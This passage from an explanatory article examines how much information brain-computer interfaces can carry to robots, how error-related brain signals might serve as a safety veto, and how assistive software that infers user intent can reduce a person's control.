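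This way of counting makes some BCI results look more modest. The fastest participant in the 2017 study typed 39 correct characters a minute, or about 0.65 bits per second, although he reached 3.7 on the grid, where the targets were random. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words a minute, or about 4.7 bits per second. This way of counting also means that ten bits per second on Neuralink's cursor is not equivalent to ten bits per second of typed English.

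The typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which is 11.8 bits per second. Other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is an order of magnitude rather than a constant. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of electrodes, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about this rate however many electrodes he had.

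Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight". Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* also objects to the assumption that 10 bits per second captures everything. Paradromics sells high-capacity implants, so it has an interest in the answer, but another article on its website, Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts that behaviour stays below 50 bits per second across many tasks. Jiang adds that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. They don't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, though nobody has measured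 one.

Sauerbrei's objection seems right, and it matters for robots because a walking robot has to recover from trips. But these signals are not choices, and neither is an ErrP. A future decoder might read hundreds of such bits a second, and a robot might make good use of them. As Jiang points out, though, the brain's language system can activate a word as one of several candidates without the person ever deciding to say it. Such bits give the robot evidence about the person, but they become instructions only after the person selects or confirms them, which is the slow step.

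### What a robot arm takes in

Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, and its controller needs a new position for each of them 50 times a second. If each position takes 8 bits, enough for 256 steps, the arm takes in

7 × 50 × 8 = 2,800 bits per second.

A person conveying ten bits per second would need nearly five minutes to spell out one second of this movement.

This figure measures how much data a wire carries, which can be much more than the information anyone wants to send. *EMG Tokenization Preserves Movement Information at a Fraction of the Bitrate* (2026) does the same multiplication for recordings of muscle activity. Even after compression, 320 channels with 50 updates a second and 10 bits per update come to 160,000 bits per second, which is more than the number of decisions anyone makes about how to move in that time.

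The figure of 2,800 bits per second is too high because a joint can't jump to any position between updates. If a joint has a range of 180 degrees, each of the 256 steps is about 0.7 degrees. If it never turns faster than 90 degrees a second, it moves at most 1.8 degrees between updates, so its next position is within three steps of the last one in either direction. Specifying one of those seven positions takes 2.8 bits instead of 8, which reduces the total to about 980 bits per second.

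Smooth movements need much less. A computer could send the arm only the final position of each joint and the duration of the movement, and software in the arm could fill in a smooth curve. These eight numbers, at 8 bits each, total 64 bits, or 32 bits per second for a two-second movement. Hochberg and colleagues' participants similarly had less to specify, because they steered the hand and the arm's controller worked out how to move the joints.

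Human bodies seem to work in much the same way. Paradromics calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second. In Jiang's account, someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only which face to turn, while practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism determine the rest.

### The minimum for staying upright

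Compression works as long as the software can predict the movement. A robot that might fall over can't rely on prediction for long, because small errors grow. Control theorists have worked out how much information it needs at a minimum. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states the basic result, usually called the data-rate theorem, for linear systems without noise. In bits per second, the link between the sensors and the controller has to carry at least

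*R* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)/ln 2

where each λ is the rate at which one kind of error grows if nobody corrects it.

To see why, imagine that the controller knows a pole's tilt to within one degree. As the pole falls, that uncertainty grows to two degrees. One bit can tell the controller whether the tilt is in the upper or lower half of that range, which brings the uncertainty back to one degree. The controller therefore needs one bit each time the uncertainty doubles. With fewer, the uncertainty keeps growing until the controller can't tell which way to push, however good its software is.

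For a weight on top of a light one-metre pole that pivots at the bottom, the growth rate is the square root of gravity divided by length:

λ = √(9.81/1) ≈ 3.13 per second

The tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so the minimum rate is 3.13/0.693, or about 4.5 bits per second. A humanoid robot standing still, with its weight centred about a metre above the floor, behaves roughly like this kind of pole. It can fall sideways as well as forwards, so it needs at least 4.5 bits per second for each direction, or 9 in total.

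Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theorem on a real pole 18 centimetres long, which two small propellers kept upright. Shorter poles fall faster, and this one had a growth rate of 7.32 per second, for which the theorem requires at least 10.56 bits per second. That is about the rate Zheng and Meister estimate for a whole human being. The pole stayed up with messages containing only 8.66 bits per second. This is consistent with the theorem because the sensor sent a message only when the error reached a threshold, so the timing also carried information. When the researchers allowed longer delays, the timing carried less information and the messages had to contain more.

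The theorem's minimum assumes favourable conditions. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that a controller must also allow for uncertainty about the machine's exact properties, such as its weight. Noise is a more serious problem for a brain link. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over many noisy channels, the probability of a large swing away from balance falls only slowly with the size of the swing. A robot can therefore still fall now and then even if its link carries enough bits per second on average.

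In theory, a person with a link that carries ten bits per second could barely keep a humanoid upright, with one bit per second left for everything else. The four-option EEG decoder is nearly 40 times too slow to keep it upright. But the information needed for balance doesn't have to come from a person. A motion sensor in the robot's body can supply far more than 9 bits per second over a short wire, which leaves the person free to decide where the robot should walk.

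A robot arm bolted to a kitchen counter doesn't fall over, and if its brakes lock when commands stop arriving, the theorem's minimum is zero. The arm still needs information to do anything useful. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) proposes a different minimum that also covers stable systems.

### What is left for the person to choose

If the parent's tablet offers 16 objects, 4 actions and 8 places to put things, there are 512 possible instructions, and choosing one takes 9 bits. The table compares the shortest time each link would take to send that choice with the time it would take to send one second of uncompressed joint positions.

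| Link | Bits per second | One of 512 instructions | One second of joint positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, four options, 80% accuracy, four seconds each | 0.24 | 37 seconds | 3.2 hours |
| Fastest participant of Pandarinath and colleagues, 6 × 6 grid | 3.7 | 2.4 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Neuralink's claim, as given by Tesla North | 10 | 0.9 seconds | 4.7 minutes |

Even with the slowest link, a patient parent can tell the robot to put the knife by the sink. None of the links can specify the movement as it happens, so the robot's software has to supply most of it. The nine bits don't specify the knife's path. An engineer could add a setting for keeping well clear of people, and the parent would need only one more bit to choose it, but the parent can choose only from options that someone has provided.

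Zheng and Meister think that most paralysed people would do better with speech than with a brain link, since they can still talk and a robot that predicts their likely requests needs only a few words. They estimate that comfortable spoken English carries about 13 bits per second. A parent who can talk could therefore send little or no more information through a brain link, and would need some other reason to wear the cap, such as a faster reaction.

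A veto conveys little information by this measure. If one movement in twenty should be stopped, even a perfect decoder conveys an average of only 0.29 bits per movement. Yet stopping the knife could matter more than every other instruction the parent gives that evening. The bit rate limits how precisely a person can specify what a robot does, but even a one-bit signal can prevent an injury if it is correct and arrives in time.

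## Can a brain signal stop a robot in time, and can it be relied on?

The error-related potential (ErrP) is the obvious signal to use as a veto, since people produce it without deciding to. But in an MIT and Boston University experiment, the decoder took about 0.8 seconds from the start of a robot's wrong movement to detect the ErrP, longer than drivers in a simulator took to press the brake. And if a robot seldom makes mistakes, most of the stops triggered by even a fairly accurate detector will be false alarms.

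### What evokes an ErrP, and how a decoder finds it

An ErrP can follow a person's own mistake or one they watch another person or a robot make. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, add that the person may not be conscious of having noticed the mistake. Fava, Villani and Sabattini, in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, define the ErrP slightly differently, as a response to an unexpected action. Mistakes are often unexpected, but either can occur without the other. If the robot jerks its arm back to avoid a child's hand, the parent might well produce an ErrP although the robot did the right thing. If it has carried the teapot over the child's head every evening for a month, the parent may no longer be surprised and so may not produce one.

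Averaged over many trials, the response is typically a short dip in voltage, followed by a short peak and a longer dip. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues saw it as early as 200 milliseconds after their robot moved, with the first dip at about 250 milliseconds, and it was strongest over the centre of the head. Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) traces it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's two halves. A robot has to act on single trials, in which this pattern is hard to see among everything else the electrodes pick up.

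In the MIT and Boston University experiment, a switch under the robot's arm opened when the arm lifted off the table, which gave the software an exact starting time. The software recorded the next 800 milliseconds from 48 electrodes, filtered the signal and kept the nine channels nearest the centre of the head. It then compared the recording with two averages from earlier trials, one for trials in which the robot had been right and one for trials in which it had been wrong. The decoder combined the resulting 199 numbers into a single score and reported an error-related potential (ErrP) if the score passed a threshold.

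The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest value of

cost = √[0.7(1 − *s*)² + 0.3(1 − *c*)²]

where *s* is the sensitivity, the share of real errors the decoder detects, and *c* is the specificity, the share of correct actions it leaves alone. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make missed errors count for more, because a missed error could injure someone. But the formula takes no account of how often the robot makes mistakes, which matters a great deal outside the laboratory.

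The decoder's output also doesn't show what kind of mistake occurred. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes an experiment with two versions of a cursor task. Researchers could distinguish the errors in each version from correct movement, but they couldn't tell the two kinds of error apart. A robot that detects an ErrP can stop, but it has to work out separately what to do instead.

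### From a wrong movement to a stopped arm

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues hoped that people supervising factory robots could one day communicate "stop" instantaneously, but their own decoder was slower. The 800-millisecond recording started when the arm moved, so it includes the time the person needed to notice the error and the time the brain took to respond. The software then took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to decide. An arm moving at one metre per second travels about 82 centimetres in that time. If it then slows steadily to a halt over 0.2 seconds, it covers another 10 centimetres.

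Later work used similar timing. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, researchers fitted a recording window to each participant. On average, the window began 0.45 seconds after the error and lasted 0.385 seconds, so it ended about 0.84 seconds after the error.

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues didn't compare their decoder with a person pressing a stop button, but a study of drivers braking is a reasonable substitute. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving*, Haufe, Treder and colleagues (2011) tested whether brain and muscle activity could reveal that a driver was about to brake. According to TU Berlin's notes on the data, eighteen people drove a virtual car for three 45-minute blocks, with electrodes on the right leg and at 59 places on the scalp. They followed another car closely and had to brake at once when it braked abruptly.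 In Scientific American's *Fast Brake*, Benjamin Blankertz, one of the researchers, gave the average reaction time as 660 milliseconds.

A simulated assistance system that used both EEG and muscle signals detected emergency braking 130 milliseconds earlier than one that relied on the pedal. At 100 kilometres an hour, that shortens the braking distance by 3.66 metres. The decoder looked for a sequence in which the driver's brain registered the hazard, evaluated it and prepared to move the leg, rather than for an ErrP.

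The table applies these times to an arm moving at one metre per second, with an assumed 0.2 seconds of braking in each case and no allowance for any delay in sending the signal to the robot.

| What triggers the stop | Time before braking begins | Total distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| ErrP, with 0.8 seconds of recording | 0.82 s | 92 cm |
| ErrP, if 0.5 seconds of recording were enough | 0.52 s | 62 cm |
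| Foot on a pedal | 0.66 s | 76 cm |
| EEG and leg muscles, before the pedal moves | 0.53 s | 63 cm |

The half-second recording is hypothetical. ErrPs usually appear within that time, so a faster decoder seems possible, though it would have less of the waveform to analyse. The drivers also had an advantage, because they knew the car in front might brake and had a foot near the pedal. A parent on the other side of the kitchen might need several seconds to reach a button. For someone who can't press a button, stopping the arm after 92 centimetres is much better than not stopping it.

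Press reports can make the brain signal sound faster than it is. According to *Robots Read Brain Signals and Stop Mistakes in Real Time*, a Gadget Review article about the Oklahoma State research, the brain spots a robot's mistake 300 milliseconds before a hand can hit the emergency stop. The university's account doesn't include that figure. The figure may be roughly right for when the brain first responds, but the robot arm keeps moving while the decoder records the rest of the waveform.

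An earlier signal may also come before the person has made up their mind. Blankertz pointed out that a driver might notice a hazard and prepare to brake, then decide at the last moment to swerve instead. He said his team could not find the "point of no return" in the brain signal. A car that braked on the early signal might therefore brake just as the driver was swerving to avoid the hazard.

Slowing the arm is a more dependable way to gain time. At 25 centimetres a second, with the same braking force, an arm stopped by the 0.8-second decoder would travel about 21 centimetres instead of 92. A distance sensor on the arm could also detect a nearby child without waiting for the parent to notice, much as cars already detect possible collisions from outside measurements. The parent's brain signal can help only when the danger depends on information the sensors don't provide, such as that the child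 is about to climb onto the table.

### Two experiments with a robot called Baxter

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues recruited 12 people who had not trained for the task. Each sat half a metre from Baxter, a humanoid robot, while a light showed which of two objects was correct. Baxter then moved its arm sideways towards one of them. Seven people only watched. For the other five, the researchers decoded the EEG live, and if the decoder found an ErrP, Baxter switched to the other object before reaching forward. The researchers programmed Baxter to choose wrongly 30% of the time in these live sessions. They left out one of the five, who had been meditating.

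The decoder classified only about 64% of trials correctly, even when the researchers analysed the live sessions afterwards with more of each person's data for training. Because there were two objects, Baxter would end up at the right one whenever the decoder was right. So a robot that obeyed a decoder this accurate would succeed in about 64% of trials, while one that ignored it would succeed in about 70%. The threshold may partly explain the low accuracy, since it allows more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors.

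A second ErrP was more promising. People often produced it when Baxter acted on a misreading of their EEG, and it was about twice as large as the first and varied less from person to person. When Baxter had wrongly abandoned the right object, the decoder classified 87% of these responses correctly in later analysis. But the second ErrP appears only after the robot has visibly acted on the misreading. An arm moving at one metre per second would travel another 80 centimetres during a further 0.8-second recording.

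A follow-up, *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018), added muscle signals from the forearm. Seven untrained people watched Baxter move a power drill towards one of three targets on a mock aeroplane fuselage. If the decoder found an ErrP, the robot stopped, and the person bent their wrist left or right to scroll to the correct target. They could also interrupt the robot with the same gesture at any other time. Baxter's first choice was right in 69.5% of trials, and its final choice in 97.3%.

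This is a large improvement, but much of it may have come from the wrist gestures. The EEG networks were trained on data from three other people, and each had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.70. Given one trial with an error and one without, a network would score the error higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since people could use gestures to correct the decoder's mistakes as well as the robot's, we can't tell from the 97.3% how much the ErrPs contributed.

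Trials in which the decoder found an ErrP and the person then chose a new target for the robot also took an average of 8.2 seconds longer than trials without any intervention. This included a deliberate 3.5-second wait after the last gesture, in case the person made another. The gesture detector responded about 1.1 seconds after the wrist began to move. The 2020 journal version, DelPreto's *Plug-and-play supervisory control using muscle and brain signals*, again reports on seven people and adds an analysis of which training data help the gesture detector work for new users.

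In both experiments, the decoder only had to examine a short period after a movement with a known start, whereas a parent in a kitchen could notice a mistake at any moment. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) came closer to this situation. Fifteen people steered a robotic arm with their right hand, and in 30% of trials the arm froze unexpectedly. The decoder monitored the EEG continuously, and when it detected an ErrP after the freeze, the person regained control. It had a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 86.8%. The study shows how well a decoder can detect errors at unknown times, but it doesn't test using an ErrP to stop a robot.

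Some decoders are more accurate. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* reports 90% balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for people interacting with a real robot. Individual results ranged from 73% to 98%, so a veto that works well for one person might be much less reliable for another.

### Rare errors and false stops

The robots in the live MIT experiments made a mistake in about 30% of trials. A household robot would have to be far more reliable. Suppose one performs 1,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong. A detector that is right 80% of the time, on both errors and correct actions, will catch eight of the ten errors. It will also stop the robot during 20% of the 990 correct actions, or 198 times.

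The probability that a given stop is justified is

*P*(error | stop) = *s* × *e*/[*s* × *e* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*)]

where *e* is the share of actions that are errors. In this example, it is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. The table gives averages for 1,000 actions.

| Detector | Errors made | Errors caught | False stops | Stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right on both kinds | 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
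| 95% right on both kinds | 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Rates from Lopes-Dias and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 131 | 5% |
| Rates from Lopes-Dias and colleagues | 300 | 210 | 92 | 69% |

When 1% of a robot's actions are errors, about five stops in six are false even if the detector is 95% accurate. A detector can seem much more reliable in a laboratory test, where errors are more common. At the rates Lopes-Dias and colleagues reported, more than two-thirds of stops are justified when 30% of actions are errors, but only about one in 20 when 1% are. For half of its stops to be justified at that 1% error rate, a detector that catches 80% of errors can raise a false alarm on only about 0.8% of correct actions.

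A false stop is often a nuisance, but it can also be dangerous. The robot might halt while holding a pot of hot tea above a child, and a walking humanoid that froze mid-step would fall over. A person may also get used to false stops and start overriding them, or take the cap off, and then the detector would catch none of the errors.

An engineer can reduce false stops by requiring more evidence before the robot halts. The next table assumes that each detector is right 80% of the time and that the detectors' errors are independent.

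| Rule | Errors caught, out of 10 | False stops, out of 990 correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 8 | 198 |
| Both of two detectors agree | 6.4 | 40 |
| Either of two detectors is enough | 9.6 | 356 |
| At least two of three agree | 9 | 103 |

Requiring two detectors to agree removes four-fifths of the false stops but nearly doubles the missed errors, from two in ten to 3.6. Requiring agreement from any two of three detectors reduces both compared with a single detector, but only if the three signals are independent, which they rarely are in practice. A parent looking at their phone will produce neither an error-related potential (ErrP) nor a gesture, and clenching the jaw can disturb several EEG channels at once.

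DelPreto and colleagues used the "either" rule, under which an ErrP or a gesture could stop the robot. This was practical because the gesture detector raised only 17 false alarms in more than 18,000 seconds, or about one every 18 minutes. Their software classified the muscle signal 80 times a second and accepted a gesture only if at least 60% of the last 12 results agreed. This check delays the stop by about a tenth of a second, or 10 centimetres of movement. In separate tests of the gestures alone, its main benefit was to keep the software from counting one gesture several times.

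Repeated detection is harder with ErrPs, because one mistake produces one brief response. Overlapping pieces of the same recording share most of their noise, so classifying each of them adds little information. Another ErrP will occur only if the robot does something else that looks wrong.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

These calculations assume that somebody is watching the robot. DelPreto and colleagues removed trials in which participants said they had been distracted. This is a sensible way to test a decoder, but a veto is most likely to fail when the parent is distracted. If the parent watches the arm 70% of the time and the decoder catches 80% of the errors the parent sees, it catches only 56% of all errors.

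The parent may also watch carefully and still not recognise the mistake. If they don't know the teapot's lid is loose, they won't be alarmed when the robot tilts the pot, and even a perfect decoder would have nothing to detect. A veto based on ErrPs can't protect against dangers the person doesn't understand.

Tiredness and lapses of concentration make decoding harder too. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* warns that misclassifications caused by a drop in concentration could make a moving device collide with something. Spinal cord injury may also affect the signal. *Feel Your Reach* describes a comparison of eight people with such injuries and eight without. The injured group's ErrPs varied more in shape and had smaller peaks on average, although participants in either group who had a clear ErrP still got results above chance. Some of the people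 who would benefit most from a brain-operated veto may therefore have a weaker signal for it.

Equipment failures can also stop a veto from working. With a veto, the robot carries on unless it receives a signal, so it will carry on if an electrode comes loose, a battery runs flat or the wireless connection is lost. A decoder that has drifted out of date can fail in the same way, and nobody may notice until the robot does something dangerous and doesn't stop.

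Someone could also deliberately interfere with the link by adding electrical noise near the electrodes, tampering with the decoder, or changing its messages on their way to the robot. Encryption and authentication can protect the messages but not the voltages that reach the electrodes.

### Moving only with permission

Engineers can reverse the default, so that the robot moves only while it receives a valid permission signal. Many lawnmower engines similarly run only while the user holds down a bar on the handle. If the parent's cap slips off, the robot stops, whereas one that stops only when it receives a veto would keep moving. Interference that blocks the permission signal also stops the robot, but a forged signal would still let it move.

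An ErrP appears only when something seems wrong, so it can't serve as permission to continue. The robot could check that the electrodes have good contact and that data are arriving, but this shows only that the equipment works. To show that they are paying attention and want the robot to continue, the person has to keep producing some other signal, such as an imagined movement. This is tiring, and the decoder will sometimes miss the signal. If it does so in 5% of one-second periods, and the misses are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of the robot's ten-second movements.

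*NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) applies a milder version of this idea to the start of an action. Its software uses EEG, muscle activity and eye tracking to estimate, from zero to one, how ready a person is to commit to an action. The estimate has to stay high for a set time before the robot acts. The threshold for switching on is higher than the one for switching off, so small fluctuations don't make the system flicker between the two. The software also checks that the action is feasible for the robot. This caution is sensible because, as the researchers point out, muscle activity from ordinary tasks can trigger such systems by accident. The researchers tested the software by replaying recorded signals to a robotic arm, so they haven't yet shown how people react when the arm waits for them.

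Other safeguards don't depend on reading the person correctly. Hemanth Manjunatha's group at Oklahoma State combines ErrPs with Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for rules about how measurements may change over time. A rule for the kitchen might be

always (*d* > 0.3)

where *d* is the distance in metres between the blade and the nearest person. Another could require the arm's speed to reach zero within 0.2 seconds of every detected ErrP. Software can check such rules against the robot's planned movements and reject any plan that breaks them.

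According to Oklahoma State University, a detected ErrP can make the robot slow down, stop or return control to the operator. Manjunatha speaks of combining human intent with "mathematical guarantees". Any such guarantee covers only the written rules, not whether the decoder notices an ErrP, and it holds only if the robot measures things like *d* correctly. The university's account gives no delays, error rates or number of participants, so the system can't yet be compared with the MIT ones. The distance rule seems the more valuable part, because it would protect the child even if the parent had left the room.

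Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, describe a monitor called GUARDIAN that tests each decoded command before the robot acts on it. The decoder estimates the probability that the person is imagining a movement of the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue, and each one stands for a robot action such as grasping. EEG decoders are often overconfident, so GUARDIAN first moves the probabilities closer together. For one decoder the formula is

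*q* = 0.8*p* + 0.2 × ¼

for each option, where *p* is the decoder's original estimate. It then measures the remaining uncertainty as

*H* = −(sum of *q* ln *q* over the four options)/ln 4

which is zero if one option is certain and one if all four are equally likely. GUARDIAN halts the robot if *H* reaches 0.75. Suppose the decoder gives one option 85% and splits the rest evenly. Then *H* is about 0.63 and the command passes this test. At 70%, *H* is about 0.79 and the robot halts.

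GUARDIAN also halts if the EEG contains too much activity at 20 to 45 cycles a second, which is often a sign of muscle movement, or if the decoder's top-ranked option keeps changing. A command that passes these tests still has to produce a valid plan, such as one involving an object within reach. Together, the checks take less than a millisecond, so they add almost nothing to the delay.

Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on existing recordings from nine people, none of whom were controlling a robot. The four decoders were right in only 27% to 46% of test trials, where guessing would get 25%. The paper reports a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%, counting a trial as safe if GUARDIAN halts a wrong command or lets a correct one through. This is different from the share of trials in which the robot would have done what the person wanted, and a monitor that halted every time would score between 54%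 and 73%. GUARDIAN itself halted 52% to 71% of trials. For the best decoder, the reported figures imply that about one in 13 of the commands GUARDIAN let through was wrong.

Even these figures call for some caution. In a separate noise test, the paper reports a safety rate of 36.5% for clean recordings, which is hard to reconcile with 94%. With the settings listed for one of the other decoders, *H* would exceed 0.75 even if the decoder were completely certain, so GUARDIAN should have halted every trial, but the paper reports that it halted 68%.

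More reassuringly, the monitor halted more trials as the signal faded. Over a 50-minute session, the best decoder's accuracy fell from 48% to 43%, while the share of trials GUARDIAN halted rose from 49% to 58%. Stopping more often as the user tires is frustrating, but it is safer than continuing to act on increasingly inaccurate guesses.

GUARDIAN failed most often when the decoder was confident but wrong (42% of failures). Another 18% of failures occurred when it accepted muscle activity as an imagined movement. Kim and Parker Jones do not cover deliberate attacks, but a forged signal would pass every test GUARDIAN applies to the EEG if it was clean and steady and the decoder classified it with high confidence.

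## Who is in control when AI fills in what the signal leaves out?

Brain signals can specify little, so engineers use shared autonomy, which means any control in which the robot's software completes, corrects or blends with the person's commands. People have used it to finish tasks they couldn't do at all without it. But the software has to infer what the person wants, and the more control it has over the movement, the harder it is for the person to override a wrong inference.

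### Guessing which cup

Suppose a woman who can't move her arms is steering a robot arm with an EEG cap. A glass of water stands to her left and a cup of tea to her right. Every second the decoder reports either "left" or "right", and it is correct 70% of the time. The robot's records show that she has chosen tea on nine mornings out of ten, but this morning she wants water.

Before she gives any command, the odds of water against tea are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a command *c*:

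P(water | *c*)/P(tea | *c*) = [P(water)/P(tea)] × [P(*c* | water)/P(*c* | tea)]

The last fraction compares how likely the command is under each wish. The decoder reports "left" 70% of the time when she wants water and 30% of the time, by mistake, when she wants tea. Each "left" therefore multiplies the odds that she wants water by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, as long as the decoder's errors are independent.

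After one "left", the probability that she wants water is 21%. It rises to 38% after two and 59% after three, so the robot's estimate favours tea until the third command. The chance that the decoder reads all three commands correctly is only 34%. If she had chosen tea on 99 mornings out of 100, she would need six "lefts" in a row before the estimate favoured water.

It still makes sense for the robot to use information about her habits and surroundings, because the signal alone is so poor. In 2007, *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* already used context to interpret wheelchair users' commands.

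### Pushing against the robot

Once the software has an estimate, it can blend its own command with the person's:

*u* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *ar*

Here *h* is the velocity decoded from the person, *r* is the velocity the software would choose, and *u* is the arm's actual velocity. The number *a* sets the software's share of control, from 0, where the person fully controls the movement, to 1, where her commands have no effect on it.

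Suppose the robot has wrongly inferred that the woman wants tea and moves towards it at 10 centimetres a second, while she pushes towards the water at the same speed. If movement towards the tea is positive, *h* = −10 and *r* = 10. The table shows the result if the robot doesn't change its estimate.

| Software's share, *a* | Arm's velocity if the decoder makes no errors | Average velocity if it is right 70% of the time |
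|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 cm/s towards the water | 2.6 cm/s towards the water |
| 0.3 | 4 cm/s towards the water | 0.2 cm/s towards the tea |
| 0.5 | none | 3 cm/s towards the tea |
| 0.7 | 4 cm/s towards the tea | 5.8 cm/s towards the tea |
| 0.9 | 8 cm/s towards the tea | 8.6 cm/s towards the tea |

A larger *a* makes her correction weaker. With a perfect decoder, going from no command to pushing left as hard as she can changes the arm's velocity by 9 centimetres a second at *a* = 0.1, but by only 1 at *a* = 0.9. When *a* is above 0.5, the arm keeps heading for the tea however well the decoder works. Decoding errors lower that threshold to about 0.29, because 30% of her commands come out in the wrong direction, which leaves her an average push of only 4 centimetres a second.

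Her commands can also change the robot's estimate. After the third "left", *r* reverses and the software starts helping her reach the water. This corrects the robot much more effectively than pushing against the arm, but it works only if the software keeps updating its estimate. If an engineer makes the robot commit to a target early, perhaps to stop the arm wavering, her commands can no longer correct it this way. Engineers can also tie *a* to the software's confidence, so that it helps little when confidence is low. That is sensible, but if the robot has recorded her choosing tea on 99 mornings out of 100, its confidence will be high before she gives any command, and it will help strongly towards the tea from the start.

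### More successes, less influence

Suppose the robot skips the blending and fetches whichever cup is more probable. The next table compares its success with and without the information that she wants tea nine mornings out of ten.

| What the robot uses | Success when she wants tea | Success when she wants water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One command and her habits | 100% | 0% | 90% |
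| Majority of three commands | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Three commands and her habits | 97% | 34% | 91% |

When she gives one command, taking her habits into account raises the robot's success rate from 70% to 90% but removes her influence completely. The robot brings tea whatever she thinks, because tea is still the better guess even after a "left". When she gives three commands, she has some influence, but she gets water on only about a third of the mornings she wants it. A robot that ignored her habits would bring it on more than three-quarters of them.

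The software makes the best possible guess if every mistake is equally bad. But someone who wants control over a robot probably cares most about the occasions when they want something unusual, and an overall success rate doesn't show how well the robot does then. To find out how much of the robot's behaviour depends on the person, researchers have to test it with people who want things the software doesn't predict.

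### A copilot for the cursor and the arm

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested two AI helpers with EEG in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Three of the four participants had no impairments, and one was paralysed from the waist down. The paralysed man steered left, right and up by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both, and down by keeping still. The others actually moved their hands and feet, so their results are a weaker guide to what paralysed people could do. The researchers also tried two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day each, but couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue.

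In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight small targets around a circle and stay on it for half a second. The copilot estimated the probability that each of the eight targets, or the centre, was the goal, and pulled the cursor towards each location in proportion to its probability. The researchers had trained it on simulated commands, rewarding it for movement towards the correct goal. In the preprint, the copilot multiplied the number of targets hit per minute by 2.26 for the unimpaired participants and 4.33 for the paralysed man. A 2026 review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives the published figures as 2.1 and 3.9.

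Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. The median time between first touching a target and securing it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds, while the time to reach the target didn't fall significantly. So participants seem to have brought the cursor to the right place largely by themselves, and the copilot then kept it from slipping off. This help seems to leave the choice with the person. The copilot also couldn't rely on participants' habits, since its only inputs were the decoded velocities and the cursor's positions.

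Those cursor positions partly result from the copilot's own pull. If the copilot pulls the cursor towards the wrong target, the new position can look like evidence that the person wanted to go there. The copilot may have learned to allow for this during training, since it also influenced the cursor in simulation.

The copilot for the robot arm was much simpler. A camera located four blocks and four crosses on a table, and the person steered the arm above them. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the copilot picked it up. It put the block down when the arm came that close to a cross or to the block's original position. It didn't estimate what the person wanted, so if the arm drifted over the wrong block, the copilot picked that block up and the person had to carry it back.

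With this help, the paralysed man moved four blocks in a set order and got 93% of them to the right place. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he took about six and a half minutes and couldn't complete the task without AI. The preprint directly compared performance with and without the copilot on an easier task, moving one block at a time, and he never succeeded at that without the copilot either. But participants without the copilot had to keep the arm within a 6-centimetre radius for four seconds to make it grasp, which is hard with a noisy signal. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping this requirement.

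Lee and colleagues expect future copilots to do more, including moving the arm towards objects, and warn that this could reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. Some evidence supports this concern. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes an earlier finding that people preferred to have more control, even though highly autonomous systems can perform better than direct brain control.

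### Choosing the goal and leaving the rest

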